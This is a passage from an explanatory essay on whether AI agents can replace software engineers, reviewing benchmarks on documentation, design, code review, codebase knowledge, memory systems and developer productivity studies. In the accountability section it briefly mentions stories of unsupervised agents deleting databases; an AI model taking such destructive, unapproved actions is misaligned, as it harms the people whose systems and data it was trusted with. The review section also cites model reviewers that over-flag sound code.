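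METR published code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote to cut a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. Most of the model's comments restate the code, such as "Handle negative indices" above lines that plainly handle negative indices. One is more useful, explaining that the number of characters is one more than the number of breaks between them. But the next statement checks whether the number of characters is zero, which the comment implies is impossible. This is a single example from early 2025, but it shows that a model can write a correct, fluent comment and then code that doesn't fit it.

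Studies with larger samples have looked at documentation as a whole. In METR's 2025 review, three of the four attempts that passed the tests had documentation that was missing or incorrect by the project's standards. A year later, Scale AI found that most models still did poorly on documentation when refactoring. They often left comments that described the old structure, or added no explanation to a new shared file.

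Neither result quite contradicts Amodei. He may have meant only that a model can describe a function it has just written, which it can probably do well. The models failed by leaving out documentation that a project expects and by not updating what was already there. Both failures are probably easier to fix than poor judgement, since a second agent could check the comments after every change. But benchmarks give companies little incentive to do this. Scale AI treats documentation as nice to have, so a model can leave every comment in a project out of date and still get full credit. None of these studies measures how often a model's comments record a true reason.

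### Design documents

Amodei's claim also depends on how well models write design documents, and the evidence on this is indirect. None of these studies had experienced engineers rate a model's design documents without knowing who wrote them. Two of them show what happens when a model writes a plan and then follows it, which is one use of a design document.

In CodeTaste, writing a plan first nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score on the open tasks. When the model wrote several plans and a judge who knew the human solution picked the closest one, the score rose further, to 20.6%. The same method didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2's plans therefore often included one closer to the human solution than the single plan it would otherwise have written. An engineer choosing among the plans could add a lot, but only if she can recognise the best one without seeing the human solution.

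In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.29 when it wrote a plan before coding. The model got the main features right about as often as it did without a plan, but the share of stages where its code passed every test fell from 14.8% to 8.2%. The plans seem to have improved the structure of the code without helping with the details that the hidden tests covered.

LibraryDesignBench measures whether other agents can use a library (a package of reusable code) that an agent has designed. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 first with 48.9%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 47.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 45.1%. This method comes closer to testing a design by its consequences than asking a judge whether a document looks sensible. But a library that is easy to use today may still be hard to extend in two years, and one that suits agents may not suit people.

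These results are consistent with models being able to produce a reasonable design when someone asks for one. But Amodei's forecast depends on models choosing the design an experienced colleague would have chosen for a system that has to last, and the results can't show whether they do.

### Guessing what the request leaves out

In all of these benchmarks, the agent works alone from a written request. It can't ask the shop owner whether to hold the boots. The benchmarks therefore measure how well a model guesses what someone left unsaid, and give no credit for noticing that it should ask.

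Models are much worse at inferring unstated requirements than at following explicit instructions. GPT-6 Astra passed the tests for explicitly described features in 69% of SlopCodeBench's stages, but passed all of a stage's new tests in only 32%. The additional tests cover error handling and cases that the agent has to infer from the description. FrontierCode's short task descriptions also leave much for the agent to infer, and the higher scores of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggest that models are getting better at inferring requirements when the surrounding code contains clues.

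A shop owner's wishes aren't in the code, though. Mowshowitz complained that GPT-6.2 Astra was bad at working out what he wanted, but that is one user's impression. A proper test would have to count needless questions as well as ones the agent should have asked but didn't, because an agent that asked about everything would never guess wrong, but the owner would soon stop using it. If a question takes five minutes of the owner's time and a wrong guess wastes three hours of it, the agent should ask whenever it thinks its guess has more than about a 3% chance of being wrong (5/180).

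### Reviewing other people's changes

Several of these benchmarks use a language model as a kind of reviewer, but its job is easier than real code review because it gets a list of things to check. In SWE Atlas, for example, human experts have written down that the agent must remove four unused imports. A reviewer on a real project has to notice them without a list, along with problems nobody expected. Models are imperfect even at simpler judgements. Thillen and colleagues had a model decide which of their rules enforced an arbitrary choice, and on a small sample it agreed with a human expert 80% of the time.

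Models may also be too critical. Orlanski and colleagues cite Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which reports "systematic overcorrection" when models judge whether code meets its requirements. If most changes are sound, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 10 changes in 100 have a serious fault, and a model flags 8 of them but also flags a fifth of the 90 good ones. Then 18 of its 26 warnings are wrong. Engineers who get that many false alarms tend to stop reading the warnings.

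Human reviewers are not very consistent. METR found that maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted. An AI reviewer that agreed perfectly with the original decisions would disagree with these maintainers on all of those patches. The best example of AI review in practice is still Sumner's Bun project, where copies of the model reviewed each change and missed 19 known regressions. The project had no version without this review for comparison, so nobody can say how many other regressions the reviewers prevented.

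| Work | Best evidence | Result | Date of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes that maintainers would accept | METR, blind review by four maintainers | They would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, after adjustment | March 2026, models up to late 2025 |
| Harder changes, by maintainers' criteria | Lu and colleagues' FrontierCode, version 1.1 | Opus 5.5 scores 54.6 out of 100 | October 2026 |
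| Refactoring to a given goal | Scale AI, tests and written requirements | Fable 5 completes 55% of tasks | June 2026 |
| Choosing what to refactor | Thillen and colleagues, agreement with a past human choice | GPT-5.2 scores 7.9%, or 15.1% with a plan; no human score to compare | March 2026 |
| Keeping code easy to extend | Snorkel AI, agents extending their own programs | GPT-6 Astra passes 16% of stages, with erosion of 0.56 against 0.34 in human projects | November 2026 |
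| Technical debt in projects AI has mostly written | No good measurement in these studies | Erosion in 321 human projects rose slightly after January 2024, cause unknown | March 2026 |
| Comments and documentation | Scale AI, as an optional requirement | Most models do poorly and leave outdated comments; no measurement of whether comments give reasons | June 2026 |
| Design documents | No good measurement in these studies; LibraryDesignBench comes closest | Opus 5.5 scores 48.9% on designing libraries for other agents | November 2026 |
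| Asking about unclear requests | No good measurement in these studies | – | – |
| Reviewing others' changes | No good measurement in these studies | – | – |

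## Whether the job requires learning a particular company and codebase

An engineer who writes good code and good design documents is still not very useful in her first weeks at a company. She has to learn how its programs fit together, why earlier engineers built them that way, and what her colleagues care about. In the February interview, Patel argued that models can't learn on the job this way, and that this could keep them out of real jobs however skilled they are.

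His example was video editing. His editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and he wanted to know when a model could learn what an editor knows after six months. He had built tools that use a language model to choose the best clips from a transcript, and he rated the results about seven out of ten. He could help a human editor improve from there, but he couldn't help a model improve in a way that lasted, so he still hired people.

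Amodei replied that coding agents seemed to do without this kind of learning. He doubted people would say that the lack of it stopped the agents from doing everything end to end. Unfamiliarity with the codebase, all the code behind a piece of software, was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel suggested that coding was a special case because the codebase is an "external scaffold of memory", which few other jobs have. He also mentioned a trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI on projects they knew well. Amodei thought the point about memory supported his own view. If the codebase contains what an engineer learns in her first six months, a model can learn it by reading the code into its context, the text it can consider at once.

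Patel's point may well explain why coding advanced before video editing. But it also supports much of Amodei's position on software engineering, as long as the codebase contains most of what an engineer has to learn.

A large codebase may also not fit into the context. At about ten tokens a line, the million tokens that Amodei mentioned hold 100,000 lines, and the old version of Bun was more than five times as long. An agent therefore has to search the codebase and read what looks relevant, as a person would, and it can miss things. Patel pointed out that context lengths had grown quickly until 2023 but much less since, and that people find models get worse when the context is very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem. A company has to train its models on longer texts and find enough memory on its chips to store a record of everything the model has read. He thought a million tokens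 could equal days of human learning. If that means a working week, six months of learning would take about 26 million tokens.

Amodei said learning from context is a little weaker and more short-term than the learning people do on the job. He thought there was a good chance that models would learn continually, as employees do, within a year or two, or by February 2028. But he expected to get most of the way without continual learning.

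### What Naur thought the text leaves out

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program's text doesn't contain what its programmers know. He held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, and that the program and its documents are secondary. In his sense, a person who has a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

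His main example involves two teams. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B got the full code with notes, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its most important proposals ignored features that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. Instead, group B proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. Group A saw this immediately and suggested easy solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

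Naur thought that programmers know three things that their documents don't fully convey: how each part of the program relates to the world outside it, why each part is the way it is, and how best to fit in something new. He called this knowledge the program's "theory". There are usually many working ways to make a change, and only someone with the theory can tell which suit the design, by noticing that the new demand resembles something the program already handles. Naur believed that nobody could write down rules for seeing such similarities, any more than for recognising a face. He concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documents alone was "strictly impossible".

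On this view, a model that has only the program's text will make changes that pass the tests but ignore the existing structure, and the program will decay as those changes accumulate. The agents in SlopCodeBench let their own code decay in much this way. They kept nothing from their earlier conversations, so they began each stage as newcomers to the code. Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and by that standard an agent's program dies at the end of every session.

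Naur's evidence was two cases from experience. Group B consisted of people, so any newcomer has this problem. His point about rules is also weaker against language models than against the software of 1985. Models learn to recognise similarities from examples, without anyone writing rules, and computers now recognise faces this way. A model might therefore learn from a codebase how its designers thought, even if they couldn't have explained it, but it still can't learn facts that left no trace in the text.

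Recent writers draw opposite conclusions from Naur. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) points out that a model doesn't learn while it works with a programmer, so on Naur's view the programmer alone has to hold the theory. But the paper also builds on literate programming, in which people write a program as an explanation for readers, and on the idea that good prose can convey a program's theory very well. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) rejects Naur's view, arguing that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code, which people can inspect and run. The agents' lack of memory is a good reason to put more of the theory into the code, but it doesn't show that code can capture all of it.

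### Requests that assume the reader works there

One forum commenter gave four examples of a typical engineer's daily tasks: fixing an error reported by the company's monitoring service, moving a data store from one cloud provider to another, adding a way to cancel a scan in the company's product, and adding evaluation results to an internal benchmark. The commenter thought no AI product at the time could do such tasks for an engineering team, partly because the right solution depends on the company's existing systems, business and code.

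None of these requests involves hard programming, but to let customers cancel a scan, an engineer has to know which other programs are waiting for the result and whether the customer pays for half a scan. An agent can find the waiting programs by reading the code. The billing rule may be in the terms of sale, or nobody may have decided it yet.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's paper on time horizons, defines this kind of context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, a maintainer fixing a bug remembers similar bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether her organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. An agent can read the old bugs and the code, but the organisation's preference often isn't written down.

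### Maintainers, contractors and models on the same issues

Kwa and colleagues also measured how much it helps to know a codebase, in a very small experiment. They took five real issues from one of METR's own projects and split issue 9 in two, making six tasks. The project's maintainers fixed them as part of their normal work. Outside contractors, who were skilled but didn't know the code, attempted four of the six, and three models attempted all six several times. Reviewers scored the results as they would ordinary code changes. A score of 1 meant the change was ready to merge, 0.75 that it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 that it needed small corrections first, and 0 that it needed fundamental rework.

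| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time and score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min, 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min, 1 (slightly different version) | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min, 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

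The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Based on their results on METR's other tasks, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon therefore seems to measure how long work would take a newcomer. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a model with a 16-hour horizon could do work that takes a maintainer between 53 minutes and a little over three hours.

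Issue 11 asked only for simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. Writing comments was Amodei's example of something models already do well, yet these models couldn't do it to the maintainers' satisfaction in an unfamiliar project. They were all released in 2024, however, and newer ones would probably do much better.

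The contractors' slowness overstates the value of knowing a codebase, because some of them also didn't know the project's tools. One question they had was what DVC (a program for tracking data) was. The models knew the tools but struggled with the project's larger context. Some familiarity may also come quickly. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors, who hadn't spent those hours, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes. The estimates may have been too low, but if a few hours of reading make that much difference, a model can do the reading too.

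More recently, Greenblatt estimated in a Redwood Research post that models' time horizons are two to three times shorter on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's suite, and that this gap didn't seem to be growing rapidly. If missing company knowledge put a firm limit on what models could do, the gap should widen as they improved at everything else. A constant gap would only delay them, by 3.5 to 5.5 months at the doubling time of about 3.5 months that he gives for horizons in 2025.

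In his own long projects, the agents often made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who knew little about the project's state. That suggests they lacked judgement more than inside knowledge. But he also found that the agents weren't very good at using advice, which is close to Patel's complaint about the clips.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that learning about a company might not require a separate ability. New employees start to be useful after about a month, though settling in can take from a few weeks to more than a year. An AI that can do month-long tasks could therefore learn about the company as one of those tasks. It would have to store what it had learned, or learn it again for each new task.

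### Does a memory help?

Agents can already store some of what they learn by using a memory system, a separate program that keeps notes on an agent's earlier work and puts the ones that seem relevant into its context when a new task begins. The model's weights don't change, so this is more like consulting a notebook than having experience. If months of familiarity with a codebase are worth a lot, good notes should help.

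So far, models have gained little from memory of earlier work on a project. *VibeMemBench* (2026) consists of 111 tasks from 90 software projects and records of an agent's earlier work on the same projects. In one test, five models each received a note that had already helped another model with the same task. Their success rates rose by between 0 and 4.5 percentage points, and chance could explain all of these results. In a second test, four existing memory systems produced and chose the notes. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and memory system, the model did no better than without a memory.

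*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that memory helps an agent with some tasks and causes it to fail others. The study used 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had the agent work through earlier tasks from the same project first. On the 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it succeeded 35.3% of the time without a memory and 41.6% of the time with a memory system called A-Mem and a long history of the project. This gain of 6.3 points is 13.2 points of new successes minus 6.9 points of new failures. It equals about 2.4 points when averaged over all 344 tasks, and memory also made the agent fail some tasks that it could normally do. Most failures occurred because the agent reused an old solution without checking whether it suited the new problem.

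Chen and colleagues also gave the agent complete records of its earlier work instead of notes. With these records, it needed about 113 steps per task, down from 185 without any record. They think the notes leave out how the agent went about the work, a loss Naur would have expected. But with the full records, the agent had to process about 33 million tokens per task, compared with 6.5 million with A-Mem.

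The most useful things to remember about a codebase may be simple. *CoReMem* (2026) studies agents that do one task after another in the same changing project, and finds that the value of a memory lies mostly in references to places in the code and in checks that the agent can run. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), memories from different kinds of coding also improved results, and general insights helped most. But an engineer brings general insights from her last job, so learning them is different from the kind of learning Patel had in mind.

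Many projects also include a file, often called AGENTS.md, with instructions for agents on how the project works. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that agents follow these instructions and explore and test more thoroughly as a result, but don't do significantly better at the tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which the files made agents more efficient, though that study didn't control for how the agents received the information.

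These results give Amodei's view some support because they suggest that an agent can find most of what it needs by reading the code afresh. But nearly all of these tasks are graded by tests, and the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were selected for their clear descriptions. An agent with a complete description doesn't need to know what the boss prefers or what customers have complained about. The benchmarks therefore don't measure the kind of knowledge that Patel's editors spend months acquiring.

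### A product that nobody wrote by hand

A team at OpenAI tried to give its agents that kind of knowledge in writing. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal product under a rule that no person would write code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. The team started with nothing in late August 2025, and five months later the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users. Three engineers, later seven, had directed roughly 1,500 changes. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but OpenAI sells Codex, and the team had no comparison project.

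Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the agent's environment rather than its ability. Whenever Codex failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had Codex build it. They gave Codex ways to run the product, use it in a browser and search its logs. Their main job became providing Codex with tools, structure and written knowledge.

Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't access while it is working "effectively doesn't exist". If the engineers settled a design question on Slack, they had to write the decision in a file, or it would be as unknown to the agent as to someone who joined the company three months later. The team first tried one big instruction file, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. That may partly explain why such files helped so little in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. The team replaced the big file with about 100 lines that tell the agent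 where to look in a folder of design documents, plans and product descriptions. Programs check that this folder is in order, and an agent regularly searches it for statements that no longer match the code.

The engineers did the same with some of their preferences about code. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. Then the engineers wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents find and fix violations. The time spent writing a rule is recovered quickly in a busy project. If a rule takes 30 minutes to write and saves two minutes on every later change, it recovers that time after 15 changes. Lopopolo's team averaged 3.5 changes per engineer per day, so three engineers would make 15 changes in about a day and a half. A small shop that changes its software once a week would need 15 weeks.

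Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment. His team also doesn't know whether the design of software written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. And the team had an advantage that most companies lack, because everything worth knowing about its product was less than a year old and the people who had made the decisions were still there. At a bank with a thirty-year-old ledger, there may be nobody left who can tell an agent, or a new human engineer, why a rule exists.

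### Who knows what to write down?

OpenAI's project supports Amodei in that a company can write down much of an engineer's context, and an agent can then use it without months of learning. It also supports Patel, since people had to know what to write. The engineers still set priorities, turned users' feedback into criteria the agent could work towards, and judged the results.

An agent could do some of this writing itself, depending on where the knowledge is. Much of that knowledge is already in messages and documents outside the codebase, and the company mainly has to give the agent access to them. Patel himself pointed out that an AI can read a company's entire Slack in minutes, which no new employee can do.

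Other knowledge is held by people who would gladly share it if asked, such as the shop owner's promise to a supplier. A new engineer learns it by asking, or by making a mistake that a colleague corrects. An agent can also ask, but it first has to notice that it is missing something. The models that Kwa and colleagues studied were bad at this. In one task, they had information that a file explained how to use an interface, but they typically guessed first and opened the file only after an error. Those models are old, so current ones may do better.

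Some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as which clips Patel likes. An editor learns it from many small corrections. An agent could keep a few hundred of these corrections in its context, and Amodei says models learn well from examples in context. That might be enough to replace an editor with six months of experience, but none of these experiments tested it.

For software engineering, knowledge that people would share if asked is probably the biggest obstacle of the three. If so, the job requires a model that can identify what information it is missing, but doesn't strictly require one that learns continually. Identifying missing information is a general ability that RLVR does little to train.

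A company that dismissed its engineers would lose whatever they knew but had not written down. Naur advised a new team in that position to discard the old program and solve the problem again from the beginning, which he thought would take no more effort than trying to recover the lost theory. Agents have greatly reduced the effort of rewriting a program, as the 11-day rewrite of Bun shows. But Bun had very thorough tests, and people who knew the program well directed the work. A company without such tests or people might not find out which odd features of the old program its customers relied on until those customers complained.

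## Whether people stay in the job for reasons other than skill

A company might keep its engineers even if an AI matched their abilities and their knowledge of the codebase. Somebody would still have to choose what the software should do and take responsibility when it failed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that these duties will keep people in the profession and that better models alone won't change this. If they are right, neither coding skill nor general capability is enough to automate the job.

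### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the work to a sandwich with three layers: deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying the software and planning. Executing covers design and coding. Delivering covers testing, integration, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Engineers constantly move between the layers. In the shop example, deciding includes choosing whether to hold the boots for a customer whose transfer is on its way, executing includes writing the payment code, and delivering includes making sure the accounts add up at the end of the month.

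AI has so far compressed the middle layer of software work, coding and debugging. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a keynote speech, Narayanan guessed that this layer was only about a third of the work to begin with. He and Kapoor therefore think that instant and perfect code would be a small change from today. They expect the outer layers to resist compression for reasons of authority, accountability and understanding.

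Authority matters because somebody has to weigh user needs, market demand, the organisation's priorities and regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more of these decisions over time. But once every company can hand a decision to an AI, making it well gives none of them an advantage, so people move on to decisions that AI can't yet make. Narayanan and Kapoor see no end to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

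The shop owner has the right to decide about the boots because she owns the shop, and she would keep that right even if an AI chose better. The engineer doesn't have that authority, and Amodei also leaves such decisions out of the engineer's job. Moving up to harder decisions could protect engineers, but only as long as they add something an AI can't, so this part of the argument still depends on capability.

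The accountability argument starts with the poor reliability of today's agents. Narayanan's team found that agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years of new models, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He compares two agents that both score 70%. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, so a company can let it do those alone. The other may fail at any task, so somebody has to check everything it does. Unreliability is a good reason to supervise agents now, but this reason will get weaker if they become more consistent.

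Narayanan and Kapoor therefore add that people can choose to stay accountable through shared norms, law and policy, even when there is no technical need for it. Liability law and industry-specific rules already do much of this. The engineer would become something like a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting. Osmani (2026) makes a similar case to fellow engineers in *Own the Outer Loop*, arguing that someone must be able to explain what an agent changed, why the change was safe, and what will happen if that judgement is wrong.

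This version of the argument doesn't require models to be bad at anything, but it is partly a hope about what society will choose. Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, even if the AI is aligned. Society could still choose that future, and companies under pressure to cut costs may want fewer supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories about unsupervised agents deleting databases spread because such carelessness is unusual, though they admit that nobody has good data on how common it is.

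Understanding is different because it is a skill. Narayanan and Kapoor think engineers need deep knowledge of the code, the business and its surroundings to make decisions and take responsibility for the results. Willison (2026), in a note on *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, partly agrees. He writes that AI already helps him decide and verify, but that his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problems and the agents' solutions.

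OpenAI's experiment with a product written entirely by agents suggests that an agent can acquire some of this understanding by reading. If agents eventually understood a company better than its engineers did, the engineers would no longer need that understanding to get good software. They would still need it to be accountable for changes, because a person can't honestly answer for a change they don't understand, so the need for understanding would keep people in the job only to the extent that the need for accountability did.

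### Agents that review, and a few people who sign

Laurie Voss, who writes about the software industry, expects agents to take over reviewing, maintaining, releasing and scaling software as well as writing it. Voss (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, admits that agents are still mediocre at these things but sees "nothing structural" that prevents them from learning, and openly treats this as an assumption. As evidence, Voss cites models' progress from fixing roughly 50% of the bugs in benchmarks of real software to roughly 95% in two years, and the best models' scores of around 59% on harder sets. Fixing bugs mostly belongs to the middle layer, so these scores are weak evidence about reviewing or running software.

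Even so, Voss has a good point about capability. Testing a release and watching its error rates are tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no reason why a future model couldn't do them well. Their remaining reason for keeping people in the job is that a person should be accountable for the result.

The two sides are closer on whether people will keep making the decisions. Voss lists three parts of the work as "possibly safe": choosing what to build, defining what counts as good, and making software a pleasure to use. Narayanan connects his view to verifiability, saying in the keynote that AI is still much better at verifiable tasks than at others and that technical skills tend to be verifiable. If skill transfers strongly from verifiable work to the rest, as Amodei expects, this reason for people to keep making the decisions gets weaker too.

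Amodei thinks demand for engineers will eventually fall by 90%, the last of his five milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to stay healthy and perhaps rise, because people buy much more software when it gets cheaper. They write that farming lost most of its jobs to machines because people can eat only so much. The amount of software people produce has grown a millionfold, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it to reach a limit soon.

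Their crane comparison also fits Amodei's forecast. A crane still needs an operator, but one operator can replace a whole crew. If coding is a third of the work and agents take it over completely, demand for software has to rise by 50% to keep the same number of engineers busy. If agents also cut the other two-thirds by 80%, demand has to reach 7.5 times its original level.

Accountability may not require many people either. Suppose a bank's 200 engineers make 1,000 changes to its software each month. If the law required only a named person to approve each release, a handful of people could do it. If it required someone to understand every change, and this took an hour per change, the bank would need about seven full-time people. If agents made ten times as many changes, it would need about 67. So accountability could keep people in charge of the bank's software while most of its engineers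 lost their jobs.

The person responsible for the software doesn't have to be an engineer either. It can be someone like the accountant who directs her own coding agent. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, a designer who builds small tools with a coding agent argues that if the remaining work is judgement and accountability, people with other training can do it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise. They point out that people had similar hopes for the early languages FORTRAN and COBOL, and that judgement about software was always harder to learn than the languages.

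### What happened when developers used AI

If people slow down the outer layers, large gains in coding should lead to much smaller gains in finished work. In the first independent trial, however, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers work on their own open-source projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

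METR, which ran that trial, started a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits' tasks took 4% less time with AI (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference, but METR (2026) thinks they probably understate the benefit.

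The reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they kept some tasks out of the trial. For example, if AI saves a developer 10% of the time on eight tasks and 80% on two others of equal length, it saves her 24% overall. If she keeps those two out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the measured saving is only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. And it couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer did something else while the agent worked.

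METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up materially, but its data are very weak evidence of how much. The 2025 slowdown is out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers' speed, but it is still a good reason to distrust what developers say about their own speed.

In a later survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive chart that would once have taken a week, even though the chart isn't worth a week's work.

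Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Amodei leads a company that sells coding models, yet in February he estimated their total speed-up at 15% to 20%, far below what most people in the survey reported.

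### A company that set out to double its output

The best study of a single company found a larger gain. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

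The company reached the target in the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising and had doubled after roughly nine months. With stricter controls for company-wide changes in the same month, the gain was 1.5 times. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger and included more features and bug fixes, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

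The gain was largest in code the company had started since 2022 and barely present in its older code, some of which dates from 2012. This fits the view that agents struggle with code shaped by years of decisions, though older code may also just need fewer new features. The company was unusually favourable to AI and didn't limit what engineers could spend on it, so He and colleagues think the results are closer to an upper bound than an average. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

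The company's experience with code review counts against the idea that delivery resists automation. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automatic reviewers covered more of the changes than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without a comment. Yet the share of changes that the company later had to undo or repair didn't rise. People remained formally accountable, but machines took over much of the checking that was supposed to make that accountability meaningful.

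Problems may still appear later, because a change that makes the code harder to extend may not need to be undone in the same month. Other companies have seen problems sooner. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. In that data, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. Both results could be right if the firm that He and colleagues studied had better tests or more careful engineers than most, but we can't confirm that from either dataset.

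### From code to releases

A merged pull request is only part of a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*) traced the effect of AI further, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier and compared what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

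| What they counted | Output with AI, compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this study as evidence for their sandwich, but they combine two different results. They compare an eightfold increase in code with a 30% increase in releases. The eightfold increase came from agents that work alongside the developer, and those agents raised releases by only 20%. The corrected figures support their argument slightly better.

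Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. From their data they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a very poor substitute for the human effort that the next stage needs. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, the formula is

output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

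An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If code and human effort both start at 1, so does output. Doubling only the code raises output to 1.21. Eight times as much code raises it to 1.26, which is about the limit while human effort stays the same. If effort doubles along with the code, output doubles too.

This arithmetic shows how a huge increase in code could lead to only a few more releases, but it can't show why the later stages hold output back. The estimate of 0.25 comes from the shrinking gains, so it would also be low if developers had plenty of finished work but saw no reason to release it more often.

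### Why releases lag behind code

A gap between code and releases could arise because models write code well but do the rest of the job badly, in which case better models would close it. But several other things could produce the same gap even if models were good at every part of the job.

Review queues are one reason other than skill that people stay in the job. *The Final Bottleneck*, an undated essay by a programmer, points out that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so reviewers could more or less keep up. It gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project with a backlog of more than 2,500 pull requests. A team that requires a person to read every change will have such a queue however good the changes are. The team can get rid of the queue by trusting automatic review, as the firm with the doubling target largely did, but whether it should depends on how good that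 review is.

Companies may also be slow to reorganise. Narayanan compares AI to electricity, which did little for factories when owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric one. It took about 40 years to develop a new layout around the assembly line, along with new ways of training and hiring workers. He thinks a similar process will take decades with AI and has hardly begun. But one willing company doubled its pull requests in ten months, which suggests that engineers can change their habits much faster, though changing who decides and approves could well take longer.

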